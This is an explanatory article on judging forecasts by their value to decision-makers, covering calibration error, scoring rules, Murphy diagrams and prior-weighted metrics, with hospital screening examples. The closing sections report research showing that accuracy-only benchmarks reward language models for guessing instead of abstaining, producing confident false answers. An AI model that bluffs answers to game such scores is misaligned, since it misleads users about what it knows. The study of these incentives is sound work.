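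To capture such losses, Hu and Wu propose *calibration decision loss* (CDL). It is the most that any user could gain if someone recalibrated the forecasts, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. They prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

A formula that tries every threshold gives CDL to within a factor of two. For System B, the largest loss is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04, for a user with an α just below 0.60, so its CDL lies between 0.04 and 0.08. The gap between ECE² and 2 ECE is wide because CDL depends on how errors are spread. When many small errors lie all along the scale, only a few of them cross any one user's threshold.

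| Measure | Users it covers | What a small value means for them |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer calibration error | Those who accept a label or abstain, and mind all errors equally | They make good use of the confidence and can predict their losses |
| Decision calibration error | Those in a family chosen in advance | The same, for decisions in that family |
| U-calibration | All with bounded gains and losses | They do little worse than with the base rate, if at all |
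| Calibration decision loss | All with bounded gains and losses | They would gain little from recalibration |

### How small the error has to be

A simpler bound applies to users with a single threshold. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that such a user's loss per case from miscalibration, in units of L, is at most the ECE. This follows from the loss formula, because when α lies between f_k and p_k, the distance from p_k to α cannot exceed the distance from p_k to f_k. System B has an ECE of 0.052, so the loss from its miscalibration is at most 52 per thousand orders for any such user, and the largest actual loss is 40.

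An ECE of 0.052 may sound small, but 52 is a large sum to a cautious user. At an α of 0.02, checking all 1,000 orders costs only 20. To see what the bound means for V, divide it by the most that a user could save, which is α(1 − o) when α is at or below the base rate. To guarantee that miscalibration takes away no more than 0.1 of V, the ECE must satisfy

$$\text{ECE} \le 0.1 \times \alpha\,(1-o).$$

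With a base rate of 10%, the limit is 0.009 for a user with an α of 0.10 and 0.0018 for one with an α of 0.02. So no single ECE is good enough for every user, and those for whom a missed case would be worst need the lowest ECE.

Measuring an ECE that small is rarely practical. For cases with a risk near 10%, chance alone would produce an ECE of 0.0018 even with about 18,000 cases in each bin. An evaluator who knows the user's α can do better by applying Hoessly's comparisons directly, estimating one rate for cases above the threshold and another for cases below it.

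### Measures that a finite test can support

If the users' thresholds are unknown, the evaluator needs a measure that covers all of them and that a test of realistic size can estimate. Such a test cannot estimate ECE or CDL when a system gives nearly every case a different probability. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with perfectly calibrated forecasts between one third and two thirds. Each forecast occurs once in the test, so in hindsight one could replace it with the actual outcome. The CDL computed from the test is therefore at least 1/9 however many cases there are, although the true value is zero.

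The distance that forecasts would have to move to become calibrated is easier to estimate, but Rossellini and colleagues show that it can be small even when trusting the forecasts leads to very bad decisions. Suppose it rains on 75% of days, and a forecaster says 74% before every wet day and 76% before every dry one. Moving each forecast by one percentage point, to a constant 75%, would make them calibrated. But a user with an α of 0.75 who trusts the forecaster takes precautions on all the dry days and none of the wet ones.

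Their own proposal, *cutoff calibration error*, is based on the difference between the number of events forecast and the number that happened, as a share of all cases. The error is the largest such difference over any range of forecasts. For System B it is 0.04, which comes from the high group. A correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order can gain the user at most twice this figure. Considering only such corrections is sensible for most systems, since few people would carry an umbrella at a 30% chance of rain but not at 60%. However, it leaves out errors that put cases in the wrong order.

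Bairaktari and colleagues remove that restriction by having users round each forecast to a coarse grid before acting on it. Their measure, soft-binned CDL, applies to the rounded forecasts and bounds the loss of every user. Its estimation error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of test cases, compared with one over the cube root for ECE with bins. In their experiments, soft-binned CDL continued to track users' losses when the best correction reordered the forecasts, but the cutoff error did not. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another measure, rankECE, that also aims to be both useful for decisions and possible to estimate. Developers can apply this work by showing users rounded probabilities and testing the rounded ones.

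If users can say how bad different errors would be for them, the evaluator doesn't have to assume the worst case. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) measures calibration error relative to a particular user's utility function and extends the approach to problems with many classes.

Theory also supports some familiar recalibration methods. Gopalan and colleagues prove that isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every user at once, so a developer can apply it without knowing how much each kind of error matters to them. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound on its cutoff error, and construct a case in which Platt scaling leaves a substantial error however much data there is. These results are compatible with the XGBoost tests, in which isotonic regression produced dangerous certainties and Platt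 scaling did not, because the theorems concern average losses with each loss capped. A rare error made with a stated probability of zero hardly affects such an average, but a hospital may still care about it a great deal.

### When the measure rewards a dishonest forecaster

Brier designed a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs, a property that calibration measures lack. A forecaster who knew the true risk of each of 1,000 orders, always near 10%, and reported it would still have an ECE of about 0.05 in bins of 20 orders, purely by chance. Announcing 10% for every order could bring the ECE below 0.01. A vendor who wants to look well calibrated on a small benchmark therefore has a reason to discard information.

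*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that all earlier measures had this fault when evaluators computed them from random samples, and it introduces one without it, the averaged two-bin calibration error. For forecasts made in sequence, Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can do three things in every situation: give accurate forecasts a low error, bound users' losses, and reward honesty. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, which seems a fair assumption in most real cases. Their own measure, which averages a calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts, then comes close to doing all three. Until such measures are in common use, evaluators can guard against gaming by also scoring value or resolution, because a vendor who reports only the base rate will do badly on both.

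### What recalibration cannot repair

A calibrated forecast matches the average risk of the cases that share it, but those cases can still differ in risk. Suppose that 100 of the 200 orders in System B's high group come from intensive care, where 75% are harmful, and 100 come from other wards, where 5% are. The group then has 80 harmful orders, so the recalibrated forecast of 40% is correct. A pharmacist with an α of 0.50 checks none of the orders and misses all 80 harmful ones, for a loss of 80. Checking only the intensive-care orders would reduce the loss to 55, with 50 from the checks and 5 from the harmful orders left unchecked.

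Perez-Lebel and colleagues split a user's total regret, compared with knowing every case's true risk, into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{miscalibration}} + R_{\text{grouping}}.$$

Recalibration can remove the miscalibration part. Comparing the recalibrated probabilities with α provably gives the best decisions possible from the forecasts alone. The grouping part, which is 25L in this example, remains until someone adds more information about the cases.

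No one observes the true risk of a single case, so the grouping part is harder to measure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues start from the *grouping loss* (GL), which is the variance of the true risks among cases with the same forecast. They estimate it by dividing the cases into regions with similar features and comparing the observed rates. If c is the recalibrated forecast, the regret per case in that group satisfies

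$$\text{GL} - v \;\le\; R_{\text{grouping}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{GL} + (c-\alpha)^2} - |c - \alpha|\right),$$

where v is c(α − c) if c is below α and (1 − c)(c − α) otherwise. (When the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero.) In the example GL is 0.35² = 0.1225, and the bounds are 0.083 and 0.132. The actual regret is 25/200 = 0.125.

The bounds imply that grouping does the most damage when c is near α. If c equals α, then v is zero, and any variation in the true risks must cause some regret. If c is far from α, moderate variation may leave every case on the same side of the threshold and so cause no regret. An evaluator should therefore look for hidden differences first among cases whose forecasts are near the user's threshold.

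In the hate-speech experiments, Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared recalibration with methods that also use the text, including fine-tuning (here, retraining a model's last layer) and stacking (training a second model on the text features and the first model's output). Their estimate of the grouping part explained about half of the variation in these methods' gains over recalibration. The Brier score, AUC and measures of calibration error explained a tenth or less. The estimated total regret predicted the full gain from fine-tuning well, with a squared correlation of 0.83.

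More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression and took at least ten times as long. Fine-tuning and stacking did better, but the slowest kind of stacking took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. A developer can use the two estimates to decide whether the extra computing time is worthwhile. These results all come from one kind of task. The estimator also detects only part of the grouping loss, so a low estimate does not show that the cases in a group are alike.

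### Calibration within groups

A partial remedy is to recalibrate separately for groups of cases identifiable in advance, a general approach that computer scientists call multicalibration. In the version that Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested, the corrected forecast is the observed frequency of the outcome among cases that share both the original forecast and a region of the feature space. This version gained less than fine-tuning and stacking did but required far fewer resources.

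Hoessly uses an example to show why groups matter. A calibrated model assigns a risk of 80% or 20% to 50 men and 50 women, and doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 50%.

| Stated risk | Men | True risk for men | Women | True risk for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% |
| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

Over all 100 patients, V is 0.60. But the ten men whom the doctors treat have a risk below the threshold, as do all the other men, so treating no men would be better. The ten women whom the doctors leave untreated have a risk above the threshold, so treating all women would be better. V is −0.25 for each sex when computed with that sex's own base rate, so a doctor who ignored the model and looked only at the patient's sex would make better decisions.

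If the developer recalibrates within each sex, the proof that calibrated forecasts do no harm applies to men and women separately, and both negative values disappear. The proof doesn't cover smaller groups, such as older women, unless the forecasts are calibrated for them too. Each further division leaves fewer cases for estimating each group's rate. If the hospital split System B's low group evenly among ten wards, each would have about two harmful orders, too few to tell a ward with a risk of 1% from one with a risk of 4%.

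## How to score a system when its users' costs are unknown

Calibration limits the harm that forecasts can do to users whose costs the developer doesn't know, but it doesn't show which of two systems is better. Suppose a health authority is choosing one screening system for fifty hospitals. Each hospital has its own α, and one system's value curve may be higher at some ratios and lower at others. To get a single ranking, the authority could average each system's losses across the hospitals, with more weight on the ratios it considers common. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event computes an average of this kind.

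### How a score adds up decisions

A user's excess loss is their expense minus what they would have paid with a perfect forecast. In units of L, a needless check adds α to the excess loss. A missed harmful order adds 1 − α, because with a perfect forecast the user would still have paid α for a check.

Now consider one order with a stated probability of harm f. If the order is harmful, every user with an α of f or more misses it. If it is harmless, every user with an α below f checks it needlessly. Multiply each user's excess loss by a weight w(α) and add up over all values of α. With a constant weight of 2, the total is

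$$\int_f^1 2(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = (1-f)^2 \ \text{ if harmful}, \qquad \int_0^f 2\alpha\,d\alpha = f^2 \ \text{ if harmless}.$$

These are the squared differences in the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the area under the curve of excess loss. Murphy found this link between the Brier score and cost–loss users in 1966. With the weight 1/(α(1−α)), the total is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1−f) if it doesn't. The average over all forecasts is the log loss, also called negative log-likelihood. Putting all the weight at α = 0.5 gives the error rate, or one minus accuracy.

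Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events has a weight function like these. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, trace this result to Savage, Schervish, and Buja and colleagues, among others. Savage published his version in 1971, and in 1989 Schervish recognised that the formula adds up yes-or-no decisions at different cost ratios.

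System B provides a check on the arithmetic. Its users fall into three ranges of α.

| Range of α | Orders checked | Excess loss per order | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.9α | 0.000045 |
| 0.01 to 0.60 | 200 | 0.02 + 0.10α | 0.029795 |
| 0.60 to 1 | 0 | 0.1(1 − α) | 0.008000 |

The areas add up to 0.03784, and twice that is 0.0757, the Brier score that Murphy's decomposition gave for System B.

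### The users behind the familiar scores

The Brier score gives equal weight to every α between 0 and 1. Half of its weight therefore falls on users with an α above 0.5, for whom a needless check is worse than a missed harmful order, and few hospitals can have such users. Only 4% of the weight falls between 0.01 and 0.05, and System B's losses in that range add 0.0018 to its score of 0.0757.

Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so thresholds between odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 count as much as those between 1 to 100 and 1 to 10. Of the weight between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99, about 18% falls between 0.01 and 0.05. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, think this emphasis may be desirable when one kind of error is far worse than the other. Schneider and colleagues call it pathological,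 because the weight grows without limit near 0 and 1. Users with thresholds that extreme can take the same action every time and hardly need a forecast. For a hospital, the extra weight near 0 is welcome up to a point, but log loss puts just as much near 1.

Accuracy is the most popular measure, although it describes only the user with an α of 0.5. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). More than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules. Researchers at CHIL favoured AUROC.

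AUROC also contains weights, as David Hand showed in 2009. For a calibrated system, Flores and colleagues give the relation as

$$1 - \text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2o(1-o)} \times \text{average excess loss},$$

where the average runs over thresholds equal to the system's own stated probabilities. System C states 5% for 94% of orders and 88.3% for the rest. Its AUROC of 0.76 therefore depends on its performance for users with an α of 0.05, who get 94% of the weight, and for users with an α of 0.883, who get 6%. For a recalibrated System B, the weights are 80% at 0.025 and 20% at 0.40. Anyone who compares the two systems by AUROC is judging them on different sets of users, and neither set has anything to do with the hospitals' costs.

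AUROC is easier to defend when users act on a fixed number of cases. Flores and colleagues recommend it if that number is unknown when someone chooses the model. If each decision is made independently and the threshold is uncertain, they recommend the Brier score or log loss.

### When the better score goes with the worse decision

System C is perfectly calibrated, and it beats the other two systems on all three of these scores.

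| System | Error rate | Brier score | Log loss | V at α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0 |
| B | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.251 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.208 | 0 |

A pharmacist with an α of 0.04 would still do better with System B. System C's lowest figure is 5%, so this pharmacist checks all 1,000 orders, as they would with no software. With System B, the pharmacist makes 200 checks at a cost of 8 and misses 20 harmful orders, for a total of 28. Checking everything costs 40 and a perfect forecast would cost 4, so System B's V is 12/36.

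The curves of excess loss show where System C gets its better Brier score. System B's advantage, for α between 0.025 and about 0.19, amounts to only 0.003 on the Brier scale. System C gains 0.028, and nearly all of that comes from users with a higher α. The Brier score correctly averages over all these users, but cautious ones occupy a small part of the range.

In 1987 Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer used the cost–loss model to explain such reversals. Forecasts can reach the same accuracy score in many ways, so two sets of forecasts with the same score can differ in value to the same user.

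With more than two actions and outcomes, accuracy and value are even less closely related. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) considered a fruit grower who chooses among three ways of protecting an orchard and faces three kinds of weather, including frosts and harder freezes. There too, making the forecasts more accurate could reduce their value.

Real forecasts show similar disagreements. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) calculated the value of forecasts of how severe an influenza season's peak would be, made by a selection of models from the FluSight forecasting challenge. Most of these models were better than historical frequencies for some range of cost–loss ratios. However, their value showed no clear relationship to their ranking on the challenge's original measure, a modified log score.

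### When one system is better for everyone

Sometimes no weights are needed because one system serves every user at least as well as the other. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell found the exact condition for this. Someone who sees only the first system's forecasts must be able to turn them, with the help of random numbers if needed, into forecasts that have the same statistical relationship to the outcomes as the second system's. If this is possible, every user who makes the best use of the forecasts does at least as well with the first system; otherwise, some user would do better with the second.

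A user can imitate System A with System B by ignoring System B's output and writing 10% on every order. But a user can't imitate System C with System B. System C's high group contains 53 harmful orders and 7 harmless ones. Collecting 53 harmful orders from System B's high group would mean taking about two thirds of that group at random, which would also bring in nearly 80 harmless orders. A user can't imitate System B with System C either. System B's high group contains 80 harmful orders and 120 harmless ones. Reaching 80 harmful orders with System C would mean adding a random 57% of its low group to its high group, which would bring the harmless orders to about 520. Systems B and C must therefore each be better for some users.

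Meteorologists call Blackwell's condition "sufficiency". In a 1988 paper, Ehrendorfer and Murphy found that accuracy scores generally cannot establish it, except when a system's accuracy exceeds a relatively high critical value. They concluded that forecasting systems should be compared on more basic properties of their performance than an overall score.

Blackwell's condition compares the information in forecasts, so it ranks System B and its recalibrated version equally. Users who take the stated numbers at face value need a different test. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm et al., 2015) provides one by plotting each system's average loss against the decision threshold. The plot is called a Murphy diagram, after Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in 1977. For yes-or-no events, it shows the curve of excess loss, up to a choice of scale. If one system's curve is never above the other's, that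 system does at least as well on every proper scoring rule, because each rule takes a weighted average of the losses across thresholds.

| Excess loss at | System A | System B | System B recalibrated | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| α = 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| α = 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| α = 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.027 |

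Before recalibration, System B does not dominate System A, because its curve is higher around 0.02 and 0.50. After recalibration, its curve is never higher than System A's. A developer can sometimes turn a disputed comparison into a clear one by correcting the probabilities. Recalibration can't settle the choice between Systems B and C, because their curves still cross.

*Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019), a paper on forecasts of financial losses, lists three circumstances in which the ranking can depend on the scoring rule: each forecaster knows something the other doesn't, a forecasting model is wrong, or the test is small. The first applies to Systems B and C, since neither can imitate the other, and more testing would not remove it. The other two could also apply.

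*Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which covers another kind of financial forecast, points out that evaluators who use the diagrams don't have to choose a scoring rule that would be hard to justify. It also describes how to build statistical tests of whether one forecast dominates another. If neither does, the diagram doesn't show which one to buy, and the health authority would have to choose weights to decide.

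### A test for agreement with decisions

Schneider and colleagues wanted to know which metrics rank systems in the same order as some weighted average of their usefulness. They start with a family of decision problems. Each problem has a parameter θ, such as the user's cost ratio, and U_θ(f, y) is the benefit to that user from acting on forecasts f when the outcomes are y. A metric M, for which lower is better, is *decision-aligned* with the family if there are weights π(θ) such that

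$$h_y\bigl(M(f,y)\bigr) = -\int U_\theta(f,y)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \quad \text{for all forecasts } f.$$

The function h_y may depend on the outcomes but must be strictly increasing, so it can change the metric's scale without changing how the forecasts rank. Schneider and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when the metric and the weighted average agree on every comparison between two sets of forecasts, including ties. They call the weights a prior, meaning a belief about which decisions the forecasts will be used for.

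Brier score, log loss and accuracy pass this test for yes-or-no decisions, with the weights already described. ECE fails it for any weights. When users decide case by case, the loss from one order doesn't depend on what the system stated about other orders, but that order's effect on ECE does depend on those statements.

An example with two orders shows this. Suppose one is harmful and both forecasts fall in a bin from 0.4 to 0.6, so the observed frequency in the bin is 0.5. Then suppose the forecast for the first order rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

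| Forecast for the second order | ECE before the change | ECE after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |

The same change makes ECE worse in one row and better in the other, but for every user, the change has the same effect on the decision about the first order in both rows. ECE therefore cannot be an average of case-by-case losses. The same argument applies to maximum calibration error, the area under a risk–coverage curve, and AUROC when it measures how well uncertainty detects errors.

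Decisions that pick the best k cases from a list are different, because they depend on how the cases compare with one another. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the metrics they examined is aligned with this family of decisions either. The metrics all respond to forecasts across the whole dataset, while the user benefits only from the top k cases.

### Prior-weighted metrics in practice

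Schneider and colleagues then build metrics that are aligned by design. They choose a family of decisions, assign plausible weights to them and compute the average loss directly. The resulting *prior-weighted utility metrics* are proper scoring rules. For yes-or-no decisions, the weights follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 that Buja and colleagues had already used for this purpose. The curve peaks at an α of 0.10, and 90% of the weight lies between about 0.03 and 0.36. Schneider and colleagues chose this shape because missed cases are often much worse than false alarms.

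To test the metrics, they trained ten kinds of model on each of five public datasets and ranked them by each metric and by their actual usefulness. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when agreements and disagreements balance. These are the median results for yes-or-no decisions:

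| Dataset | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sonar signals | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

ECE was a poor guide but still somewhat useful, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem rules out only exact agreement. The new metric had an advantage in this comparison because Schneider and colleagues drew the users' cost ratios from the metric's own weights. The ordinary proper scores did fairly well without this advantage. For picking the top k cases, even the matching prior-weighted metric had a median τ of only 0.09 on the sonar data and −0.11 on the ionosphere data.

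Schneider and colleagues' case studies are a harder test because the benefits come from real markets. In one, a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and may have to pay a penalty if it delivers more or less than it promised. The operator follows a published bidding rule that can hold back a bid when a forecast is too uncertain. They trained ten models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated the profit each would have earned in December. They resampled whole days to see how much the results varied.

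| Metric | Median τ with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Prior-weighted, first metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Prior-weighted, second metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

A τ of 0.16 means that, leaving ties aside, the metric and profit ranked 58% of model pairs in the same order. For ECE the share was 38%, so choosing the model with the lower ECE would more often have reduced profit. Schneider and colleagues overstate their result when they describe their metrics as the only ones with a stable positive relationship to profit, because both of their intervals include negative values and overlap with the others. Data from one wind farm over one month can't establish much about how the metrics rank, but they do provide a case in which good calibration didn't predict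 profit.

The other two studies involved lending. In the first, a bank decided whether to approve loans, using a threshold that varied with each customer's credit line and expected profit. Averaged over two datasets, the prior-weighted metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed most closely with the bank's results, although the thresholds in one dataset differed markedly from the metric's weights. In the second, a lender with a $15,000 budget picked the most promising borrowers from a large pool. The prior-weighted metric for top-k choices ranked second in this study.

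### Averaging over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues propose a simpler choice of weights. The evaluator names the lowest and highest plausible thresholds and gives equal weight to every threshold between them. Flores and colleagues restrict the range because they accept a 2017 criticism by Assel and colleagues that the Brier score is unsuitable for clinical models because it averages over thresholds no doctor would use. When they reran Assel and colleagues' examples, the restricted score ranked the models in much the same order as net benefit at a threshold of 5%.

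The score is easy to compute because there is no need to go through the thresholds one by one. First move every forecast below a up to a, and every forecast above b down to b. Call the result f*. Do the same to the outcomes, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b, and call that o*. The mean excess loss is then

$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\left[\text{average of }(o-f^*)^2 - \text{average of }(o-o^*)^2\right],$$

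where o here is the outcome of each case, 1 or 0. Flores and colleagues print the formula without the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every score under their own table of losses but leaves the ranking of systems unchanged.

Suppose the health authority decides that α lies between 0.01 and 0.05 in all its hospitals. System A's forecast of 10% becomes 5%, so the first average is 0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0925. The second is 0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.09034. The difference is 0.00216, and dividing it by 2 × 0.04 gives 0.027. The table compares this safety-weighted score with two others.

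| Weights on α | System A | System B | System B recalibrated | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal from 0 to 1 (half the Brier score) | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Schneider and colleagues' beta distribution | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Equal from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.027 |

System C wins clearly with equal weights on all users, loses narrowly with the beta distribution, and is no better than System A when only cautious users count. Recalibration improves System B's safety-weighted score, and all of that improvement comes from the low group. The correction to the high group, which dominates the Brier score's reliability term, makes no difference to any user with an α of 0.05 or less.

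The restricted score ignores errors that would not change the decision of any user in the range. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper, so some dishonest forecasts can have the same expected score as honest ones. If System C replaced its 88.3% with 6%, its safety-weighted score would stay the same. An evaluator who expects the users to change should separately check calibration outside the range.

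Flores and colleagues show how restricting the range can affect a real comparison. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, but authorities have disagreed on whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The comparison included two logistic regression models and two XGBoost models. Flores and colleagues set the internal decision threshold of one XGBoost model to 2% during training.

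| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss, all thresholds | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The specially trained model has the worst ordinary Brier score and log loss of the four, so a developer who selected models by ordinary log loss would have discarded it. But it performs best in the range that matters for treatment, and it also ranks first on the restricted Brier score. Moderate changes to the ends of the range did not change the ranking.

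### Who should choose the weights

One objection is that whoever sets the weights can use them to decide which system wins. The vendor of System C could argue that realistic hospitals have an α between 0.20 and 0.50. Over that range, System C's mean excess loss is 0.033, compared with 0.055 for System B. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a strategically chosen prior can favour certain models without users realising it.

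Even when the range is chosen honestly, a small change to it can reverse the ranking. Over the range from 0.01 to 0.05, System B has a lower mean loss than System A. If the authority had set the upper limit at 0.03, System A would have had the lower mean loss, 0.018 against 0.022. The order changes when the upper limit passes 0.04, and few people could confidently say whether the most tolerant hospital has an α of 0.03 or 0.05.

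Schneider and colleagues reply that evaluators who avoid choosing weights still use some. Evaluators who use the Brier score's equal weights are making an assumption about users, and it is a poor assumption for a hospital. This reply shows that standard scores aren't neutral, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Conventional scores still have a practical advantage, because vendors can't adjust them after seeing their results.

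An evaluator can get the same protection by fixing the weights before the test. Schneider and colleagues did so in their experiments and advise against tuning weights on data, because that confuses what users need with what makes a model look good. They recommend publishing the weights, covering at least two kinds of decision, and reporting conventional metrics alongside. They also suggest repeating the analysis with different weights, for example with the peak moved by half. In their sensitivity tests, they moved the peak of the users' cost ratios from 0.10 to as far as 0.90, and the original metric was still among those that agreed best with users' results.

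Flores and colleagues prefer a plain range to a beta distribution because doctors can explain why a threshold is too low or too high but can't easily say how concentrated a distribution should be. However, a range has sharp cutoffs, and the reversal at 0.04 shows how much the result can depend on them. Trying several ranges is a reasonable compromise. Both methods also make the same assumption about missed cases as net benefit does, so a hospital where a missed order does ten times as much damage as it does elsewhere has to be given ten times the weight.

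A vendor can change which system wins by choosing weights only if the systems' curves cross on the Murphy diagram. System A's curve is never lower than the recalibrated System B's, so no weights can make System A win. A published diagram shows readers which comparisons depend on the weights.

The health authority could also ask its hospitals for their cost–loss ratios and weight each ratio by the number of hospitals that report it. Suppose forty hospitals report an α of 0.04 and ten report an α of 0.50. The mean excess loss would then be 0.033 with System B and 0.034 with System C. If the authority bought System B for the forty and System C for the ten, the mean would fall to 0.025.

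## How to score language models that may answer or abstain

The hospitals in the example could set their own thresholds because the screening software gave them a probability for every order. Someone who asks a language model a question often gets just an answer or "I don't know", without a probability, so the model or the software around it has already decided whether an answer is worth the risk. To score that decision, an evaluator needs to know how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

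### From the cost–loss ratio to a penalty for wrong answers

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has a probability c of being right, giving it earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average. That is at least 0 when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is the cost–loss rule in different units, with abstention as the precaution. Abstaining gives up the point a right answer would earn, so C = 1. A wrong answer leaves the user 1 + λ points worse off than a right one, so L = 1 + λ and α = 1/(1 + λ).

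| Penalty λ | Answer when confidence is at least | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 49 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 0.0099 |

For example, a hospital could let System B release orders that look safe and pass the rest to a pharmacist. An α of 0.02 corresponds to a penalty of 49 for each harmful order released. System B releases 780 harmless orders and 20 harmful ones, so it scores 780 − 49 × 20 = −200. A perfect system would release all 900 harmless orders and score 900. Dividing −200 by 900 gives −0.22, the same V as before.

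A model that never answers scores 0 at every penalty. If a model's average score is negative, its V is negative too, and the user would have been better off if the model had never answered.

### How ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models count the share of right answers, which amounts to setting λ to 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students facing hard exam questions. If blanks and wrong answers both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

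In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns apply the penalty rule to the models' results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
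| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 | −6.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 | −1.71 |

o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08. So o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who considers a wrong answer hardly worse than no answer.

When Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right. Before that, it had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, so it had been abstaining on questions it was less likely to get right.

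Kalai and colleagues also identify a cause of false answers that precedes any testing. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. They turn such a model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and they prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of false statements the model generates, and err_class is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, no classifier can distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A model with a small δ must then produce some false birthdays.

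Calibration here means that the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text match how often those pieces occur, which is different from the accuracy of its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that avoids false statements should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, adds that false answers aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

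### What benchmarks and system cards measure

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help with the problem and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so WildBench may also favour guessing.

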